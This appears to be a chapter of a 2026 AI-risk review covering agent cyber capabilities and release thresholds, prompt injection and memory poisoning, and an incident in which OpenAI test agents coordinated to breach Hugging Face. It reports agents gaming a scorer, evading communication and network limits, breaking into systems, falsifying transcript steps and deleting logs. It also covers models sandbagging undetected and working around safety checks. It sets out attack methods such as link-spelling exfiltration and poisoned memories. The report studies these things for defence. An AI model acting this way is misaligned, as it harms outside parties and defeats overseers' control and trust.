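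Well-defended targets still stopped the agents in some tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

If an attack required all three skills and these rates applied independently, its chance of success would have risen only from 41% to 52%, and every remaining failure would have been due to detection. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

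Some critics think companies exaggerate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, although Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but a poor one to doubt the ability itself, because two companies reaching the same level at about the same time suggests that others can follow.

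### Automating AI research

Agents look better at AI research when more of the work is already defined. The company Prime Intellect let 18 models compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In this contest, progress is easy to measure, and an agent can try one change after another. In its report *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs, Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The best run took 8.7 days. Judging by the published scores, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day, so it kept finding improvements long after that.

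Longer runs did not always produce better results, and the scaffold may also have mattered. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got further in less time in one scaffold than in another.

| Model and scaffold | Gap to the human record closed | Agent's running time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (prime-agent) | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
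| Kimi K3 (kimi-code) | 45.8% | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 35.9% | 6.1 days |

A good score in the speedrun doesn't show that an agent could do research on its own, because the contest supplies both the goal and the measure of success. Earlier entries are also public, so models may have learned useful tricks from them during training. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

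METR's tests of Anthropic's Mythos models show more clearly where agents fall short. METR gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. According to *METR*, a short summary of the evaluation, an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, build and test what Mythos Preview found. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, did too little to test its hypotheses, and drew overconfident conclusions. In June, METR found that Mythos 5 still occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks.

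METR (2026) reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.2, based on testing and information from Anthropic available by 23 September. It considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, mainly because of its performance on a version of the speedrun with a limited budget. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic was able to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

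AI can speed up research long before it can fully automate it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

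That figure compares two AI models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster a whole laboratory works. If such tasks took up a third of a researcher's time and everything else took as long as before, finishing them 1.8 times as fast would speed up the researcher's work by only about 17%. A much larger speedup would require AI to help with most of the job, including choosing what to work on.

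### From test scores to thresholds

Developers compare such results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they plan to add protections or delay a release. OpenAI describes two ways for a model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal, which is close to a definition of an autonomous agent.

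In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It said Astra had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI delayed Astra's release, and days later gave approved defenders a less restricted version of an older model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI presented Astra on 3 September and classed it as the first model to reach that level (Mathrubhumi, 2026).

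The test results left that decision open to dispute. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's assessors saw Astra produce a working attack on the hardened core of an operating system within 12 hours. A company that waits for conclusive proof may cross its own threshold before it acts, but one that acts as soon as it can't rule out the ability will sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily.

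A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. This effect is harder to test than a skill, and no benchmark measures it, because the pace of progress also depends on a company's staff and computing power. METR (2026) therefore examined separately whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The first question requires a prediction, but company records can help answer the second. METR was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies.

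"Dramatically" also needs a number before anyone can apply it consistently. In August, Anthropic used a factor of 2 for comparison. Even a number may not be enough. METR had unusually good access to the company for its later assessment, but both METR and Anthropic's researchers were still unsure how to interpret the evidence.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be low, because the model remained well below Anthropic's human researchers and progress was in line with current trends. Anthropic considered the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of acceleration, the trend in benchmark results, and METR's testing.

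This approach reflects a policy change in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in an earlier system card, Anthropic then began to put less weight on whether a model crossed a fixed threshold and more on regular assessments of overall risk. An overall assessment can take account of safeguards and of evidence that doesn't fit on one scale. It also makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account, because a general judgement is harder to check than a fixed threshold.

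### Allowing for better scaffolds

Kinniment and colleagues recommended judging a planned model by the most powerful agent that people might later make from it, because someone may build a better scaffold after the tests. AISI found that two weeks of work on a scaffold's instructions and tools raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it succeeds on 50% of such tasks, and expects better scaffolds to add 10 percentage points. It should add protections at 40%. But a fixed margin can be too small for attacks with many steps. In a 32-step attack, raising the success rate per step from 96% to 98% increases the chance of finishing from 27% to 52%. The developer would need to estimate how much a new scaffold could improve each step, then recalculate the chance of completing the whole attack.

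AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an ordinary one needed, so an attacker could make seven attempts with the tokens the ordinary scaffold would use for one. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, at least one of the seven would succeed 87% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because some tasks may be beyond the model however often it tries, and repeated failures may alert the target. Still, a test that allows one attempt with a small token budget can make an agent look much safer than it is.

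Developers can adjust a model's protections after release if people use it through the developer's own servers. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everyone with extra safeguards, while approved users get Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but fewer restrictions. Because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, Anthropic deliberately set the public version's filters to block some harmless requests too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can cheaply remove its refusals, and the developer can't correct copies they have already downloaded.

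### Why the risk seemed low

Thresholds also depend on tests revealing what a model can do. AISI found that models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, sometimes too subtly for automated monitors to detect. It had not caught a model doing so unprompted. Anthropic found no such behaviour in Mythos 5.1 either, but the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

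Mythos 5.1 also appeared to ignore its limits sometimes. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. In Anthropic's internal use, it occasionally worked around safety checks, apparently to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. Anthropic had by then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

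Anthropic also reported that in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But Anthropic took the model's skill at hidden side tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

For AI research, Anthropic judged the risk to be low largely because of what Mythos 5.1 could not yet do, and METR's testing was consistent with that judgement. Limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, whereas a good safeguard may also work against a stronger model. Anthropic published its assessment on 1 September, and by 23 September METR was describing Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step up on tasks that a program can check.

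## Memory with tools: planted instructions and gradual change in behaviour

An agent that reads email can receive text from anyone who knows the address. If it has tools, a stranger's message may lead it to act. If it also has lasting memory, the message can keep affecting its actions for months. Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when nobody is attacking it, because the agent learns from its own notes and the feedback it gets.

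### How a message becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The scaffold joins the user's request and everything the tools return into one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably tell which parts come from someone entitled to give instructions. The software developer Simon Willison and others coined the term in 2022. Willison took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a form. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where users themselves try to get a model to break its rules.

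Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it encounters untrusted content, and it has a way to send data out. An agent with access to an email account can meet all three. In Willison's example, an email contains instructions for the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them.

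Stolen data can also leave by less obvious routes than email. If an agent can load an image from the web, an attacker can tell it to put the data in the image's address, which the attacker's server records. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul that extracted private data from Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic had limited the links that Claude could open, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already visited. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out what it knew by following these links one at a time. The attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed this route.

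### Blocking one element

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The third property includes changing things, so the rule also covers sabotage, such as deleting files.

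Suppose a clinic's email assistant can read incoming mail, search old correspondence and send replies. A stranger emails it instructions to collect patients' messages and forward them. Removing any one of the assistant's three abilities would block the theft, but would also make it less useful.

| Property removed | How this blocks the theft | What the clinic loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from approved senders | It can't answer new patients |
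| Private data | It can't open old correspondence or patient records | Its replies ignore a patient's history |
| Free communication | It writes only to approved addresses, or a person checks each draft | Staff spend time on routine replies |

Willison generally prefers to restrict outgoing communication, because this reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests, but planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at higher risk, since it makes ChatGPT less capable.

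Human approval works only if people read what they approve. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software decides what to allow, would have blocked 89% of these actions.

In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is good evidence that familiar injections have become much harder to carry out, but the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can invent new ones. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison wants more independent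 confirmation, and suggests that auto mode might not catch a software package whose instructions include running a second, malicious package before its tests.

### What memory adds

Meta's rule applies to a single session, on the assumption that a new session starts with a fresh context. Persistent memory breaks that assumption. Suppose the clinic's agent spends Monday comparing suppliers on the web, without access to private data. One page states that the clinic always copies its invoices to a certain address, and the agent saves this as a preference. On Tuesday, a new session sends out invoices using only files from the clinic's staff. Neither session seems to break the rule, but the saved note has carried untrusted text from the first into the second. To follow the rule, a developer would have to treat the agent's memory as untrusted input too.

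*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show why this matters. An agent that obeys a malicious email might leak one invoice if it has no memory, but if it has memory, it might leak every later invoice as well.

Researchers call this attack memory poisoning. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) traces it from AgentPoison to Zombie Agents. AgentPoison showed that a false entry in long-term memory could hijack an agent's actions. In Zombie Agents, malicious web pages led agents to store the harmful instructions in their own memory. The paper describes defences as a new area with little dedicated work.

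Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into three stages. Its chance of success is

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

The attacker controls only a document, web page or other outside text that the assistant reads. The attacker can't see the model's weights or the user's stored memories, and takes no part in later conversations. To make retrieval more likely, the attacker can reword the false memory so that its vector is close to the vectors of questions the user is likely to ask.

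Models differed greatly in how often they saved false memories, the first stage of the attack. GPT-5.5 did so in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 meant to change an agent's actions. Once the system had retrieved a false memory, models took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests. Refusing to save the text is therefore a strong defence, but if a model does save it, there is often little protection left.

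The saved note may no longer look suspicious. A sentence such as "the user always wants exported files uploaded here" looks like an ordinary preference, and the document that supplied it is no longer in the context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on two agents succeeded about 50% of the time on average, and that existing defences against prompt injection fail to stop memory poisoning. It also notes that agents retrieve long-term memories without checking where they came from.

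Yang and colleagues tested how long the effect lasts. They added malicious text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. After that session, the text could affect the agent only through memory. They tried a simple version of the text and one that another model had refined for each memory system. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna when all the tasks in a run came from the same field.

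| Memory system | Runs affected later, simple text | Runs affected later, refined text | Later tasks affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 30% |

How each system stores and retrieves information explains some of the differences. Mem0, which keeps only extracted facts, failed to store the simple text in 39% of runs. Graphiti almost always stored the text, but its search returned it for only a third of later tasks.

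Testing only the first session could have missed much of the danger. With A-MEM, the refined text produced the attacker's action in 19% of the sessions in which the agent first read it, but in 44% of later tasks. When an agent obeyed the text, the record of that session might also enter memory as a new entry that looked like a precedent. Of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved the refined text, 63% also retrieved at least one of these later entries, so deleting the original would often have left the problem in place.

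A long harmless history weakened the attack. When memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from several fields, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. In Memora, it still had an effect at least once in 45% of runs. A newly installed agent may therefore be easier to poison than one with months of notes, although the older agent probably holds more private data that could be exposed.

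### Attempts in the field

Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 real businesses, intended to influence what assistants remember. Many of the prompts were behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, asking it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The request arrives as if the user had typed it, so an assistant that checks only outside documents for planted instructions might miss it.

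Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. The effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and the company could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported in its own product. However, ready-made tools make the technique very easy to use.

Such text can affect far more through a personal agent. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Peter Steinberger built, became popular in early 2026, and Willison noted that over 114,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months. It connects a model to a user's messaging apps, files and other tools. The agent's personality, operating instructions and long-term notes are text files that it can edit. The scaffold adds the instruction files to the prompt at every turn, so one bad edit can affect everything the agent does afterwards. By default, the software also runs the agent every 30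 minutes to check whether anything needs attention.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual computers, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used them and tried to make them fail.

One researcher, who had no authority over an agent named Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it tried to do so when reminded of the date. It also removed people from the server after the researcher added their names to a list of banned members. Someone checking Ash's memory file would have seen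 only a link, because the harmful instructions were in the linked document and the researcher added them after Ash had saved the link.

Other failures needed no planted memory. An agent named Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the full email. Agents also resisted many attacks. They rejected instructions hidden in an image and in encoded text, and one refused to forge an email's sender address despite several attempts to present this as a harmless exercise.

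These cases can't show how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the failure rate is unknown. Several researchers, for instance, failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. Even a known rate would differ from the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to break the agents. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, and the scheduling features often malfunctioned, so the study provides little evidence about agents that run for weeks on their own.

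### Change without an attacker

An agent can also acquire bad habits from its own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution and tests four ways it can happen: changes to the model's weights, its memory, its tools, or the workflow that connects the steps of a task.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the added text must have caused the change. Repeating the test with irrelevant notes of the same length would show whether any long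 text has a similar effect.

A second experiment examined what agents learn from feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one medical case, reassuring patients had earned good ratings, and the agent recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked before over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. When the researchers removed the memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer.

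That control is strong evidence that the memories caused the unsafe answers. The 60% figure is a poor guide to everyday risk, though, because the researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut. In a more natural test, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with 100 rounds of simulated customers. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. In the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. One simulation with ten test questions can't establish how common such jumps are, but it shows that regular checks could look reassuring until shortly before a failure.

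Safety declined more gradually when models trained themselves on tasks they had generated. Shao and colleagues checked two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and saw a steady fall.

A tool that an agent writes and saves for one task can be unsafe when reused for another. One agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes that could still identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents behaved unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these failures, the saved tool had a security flaw from the start. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The flawed tools are closer to ordinary bad programming than to drift, but saving them means one mistake can cause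 harm many times.

Simple warnings helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss. A similar instruction lowered the average rate of unsafe answers in the feedback cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Salle and colleagues found that agents can also lose their rules through repeated summaries, but this is evidence that instructions fade, not yet that behaviour worsens. Shao and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, in simulations far shorter than a year at a clinic. Gradual change is clearly possible, but how quickly it usually happens in current agents is unknown.

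### Memory as a safeguard

Forgetting can also be dangerous. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash was already suspicious, it noticed the trick because the account's permanent ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the false identity. It deleted its memory and configuration files on request and let the impostor reassign administrative access. A lasting record of the owner's ID and the earlier attempt might have prevented this.

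Memory can also make an agent more careful over time. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, received the same request from a researcher to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When they later shared summaries of their work, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests from that researcher in future. If Mira saves that lesson, it can outlast the session just as a planted instruction can. Whether the agent becomes safer or more dangerous depends on what it saves and whether the lesson is right.

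Users of most assistants can also inspect the text saved in memory and delete any entries they don't recognise, as Microsoft advises. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that companies isolate and review persistent context and make sure it can't silently redirect sensitive actions. With these controls, a saved note at the clinic could still suggest a new address for invoices, but the payment software wouldn't use it until a member of staff had confirmed it.

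Inspection has limits, as the link in Ash's memory file showed. An agent may also destroy the evidence. Under pressure from another researcher, Ash removed names and other details from its notes and daily logs, and the impostor later had it delete the files. OpenAI lists tampering with audit records as a separate danger and recommends keeping evidence that links each action to the agent and the person who authorised it. That evidence is most useful in a log that the agent can't edit, because an attacker who controls the agent then can't use it to erase the log.

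## Many agents with a shared record

A shared record is any store that several agents can read and add to, such as a message board, a code repository or a common memory. It makes one agent's discovery available to all the others. Agents can also use it to divide up a job, because each can see what the rest are doing. When one agent's run ends, a new agent can continue the work from its notes.

Suppose the clinic's booking system has a fault, and finding the cause takes five clues, each of which makes sense only after the one before. An agent has a 10% chance of finding each next clue, and its run ends the first time it fails. A single run then finds all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Launching 100 separate agents raises the chance only to about 0.1%, because each starts from nothing. If the 100 agents run one after another, and each starts with the clues earlier agents recorded,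 they find all five clues 98% of the time.

| Clues needed | One run | 100 separate runs | 100 runs with a shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 98% |

If one lucky attempt is enough, many agents do just as well without the shared record. The record becomes more useful as more steps build on one another. The example assumes that every entry is correct, though, and a false one would mislead every later agent.

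### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest accounts are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August.

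The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have, to see what the models could do. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and they evaded the restrictions on communication and internet access.

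| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this late in the month |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage on 4 July; OpenAI's repairs erase the messages on 6 July |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents set up a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents begin large joint projects |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds join the attack |
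| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found each answer, so they tried to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the agents' efforts did not raise their scores.

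The known damage to Hugging Face was limited. Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the intruders reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside investigators and informed law enforcement. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, but OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

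### How the agents divided the work

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. At 40 tokens each, the roughly 63,000 text messages alone would have filled a million-token context window two and a half times, so no agent could have read them all at once. Agents created mailboxes, labelled their messages as questions, requests or results, and specialised in different parts of a project.

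About ten hours after an agent started the board, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget contacted that agent. The first agent sent the newcomer a file of its findings, which saved the newcomer from repeating some of the work. The newcomer became a leading coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

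Some of the projects would have been pointless for an agent working alone, because they yielded information only after the agent's run had ended or risked making its task impossible. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer for them. Several volunteers ended their own runs by taking part.

On 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, another reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then soon took part, some perhaps only briefly. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but few held back because of this. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

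### Limits of the investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, and they could not rule out deliberate deception.

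The records were also incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. About 7% of the transcripts contained steps that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed more skilful ones.

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or anything that happened after 13 July. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, but according to METR, the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

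### Two readings of the attack

Stokel-Walker reported on 22 July that Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to calling the system "rogue". Woodward thought it had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who had worked on the investigation, took a much graver view, calling the attack a major warning and possibly the last before it is too late. Cotra judged it more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

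Later evidence largely supports Woodward about the motive. METR's analysis agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest period, and found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. But Woodward spoke before the public knew how many agents had taken part. Some of them gave up their assigned task to help others, which a system that simply pursues its task would not do. Of the 100 agents sampled, 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. OpenAI suspects that this habit spread from training in which it had deliberately let agents work together.

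Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, took a position between the two. Hobbhahn saw no sign that the model had developed malicious goals, but said that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the test. The model caused harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, so the absence of malice offers only limited reassurance.

Cotra's "halfway" is a personal impression, and no scale exists to check it against. Even without it, there is a strong case for treating the attack as a warning. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for days, and OpenAI's security alerts flagged them only after Hugging Face had shut them out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone would prevent a repeat.

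The evidence about OpenAI's ordinary products is more reassuring. In later tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the models with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI ran both checks itself, after it knew what to look for.

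### Whether the attack was emergent

The attack was clearly emergent in the sense that nobody intended it. OpenAI had trained some agents to collaborate, but it meant these agents to work separately.

Whether anyone predicted it depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Seventeen months earlier, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had listed attacks by swarms of agents among the dangers. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board. But the people who handled the July outage did not know about the board, and even Cotra began the investigation expecting a few separate escapes or some kind of planned group test.

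It is hardest to establish whether the group could do something no single agent could. METR judges that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. This is convincing for experiments whose results arrived after an agent's run had ended. It is less clear for the attack itself, because individual agents made the decisive discoveries and GPT-6 Astra has since completed long simulated attacks by itself. With tens of thousands of agents running, one might have found a way in without any message board. But the agent that did find a way in had apparently started looking because of another agent's request.

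Running the same number of agents on the same tasks and budgets, but without a shared record, could settle much of this. The comparison would separate the effect of accumulation from the effect of making tens of thousands of attempts, as in the example of the five clues. METR did not run one, and OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants ablations in future investigations, but these would remove parts of the training data to find out where a behaviour came from, and would not measure how much the agents gained from sharing.

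It is uncertain whether the collaboration helped the agents overall. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not determine how much of their coordination had been a distraction.

### Ways in which groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when pricing programs at rival petrol stations keep prices high.

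In one experiment, researchers tested how two copies of GPT-3.5 coordinated in simulated traffic. They trained one copy on American rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which in the experiment told drivers to move left. Together, the copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each copy followed its own rules correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. The experiment used an old model and deliberately incompatible rules. Agents that can talk to each other could often avoid such a failure if one announced its plan and the others followed it.

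The agents in the Hugging Face incident had rules for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan, but failures still occurred. The rules sometimes worked. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file, and the first agent thanked it on returning. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none and went ahead. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an action that nobody had requested. OpenAI describes agents that blocked other agents' work with constant updates and ignored requests to pause.

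Errors also spread through the record. After a few unexplained restarts of the agents' virtual computers, one agent predicted, on very little evidence, when the next wave would come and told others to prepare. The prediction was wrong and other agents soon corrected it, but a later agent made the same kind of mistake and persuaded its peers to hurry their plans.

The incident therefore resembled collusion from OpenAI's point of view, because the agents cooperated when they were supposed to work alone. However, miscoordination and conflict limited what they achieved. Better coordination would make such a group more useful on permitted tasks and more dangerous on forbidden ones. One expert surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered 272 specialists, described systems of many agents as more a catalyst of other risks than a separate risk.

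### How cheating spreads through a record

Unlike the incident, a later set of experiments had a control group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents respond to a teammate's cheating. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked) and registered the design and predictions of each in advance.

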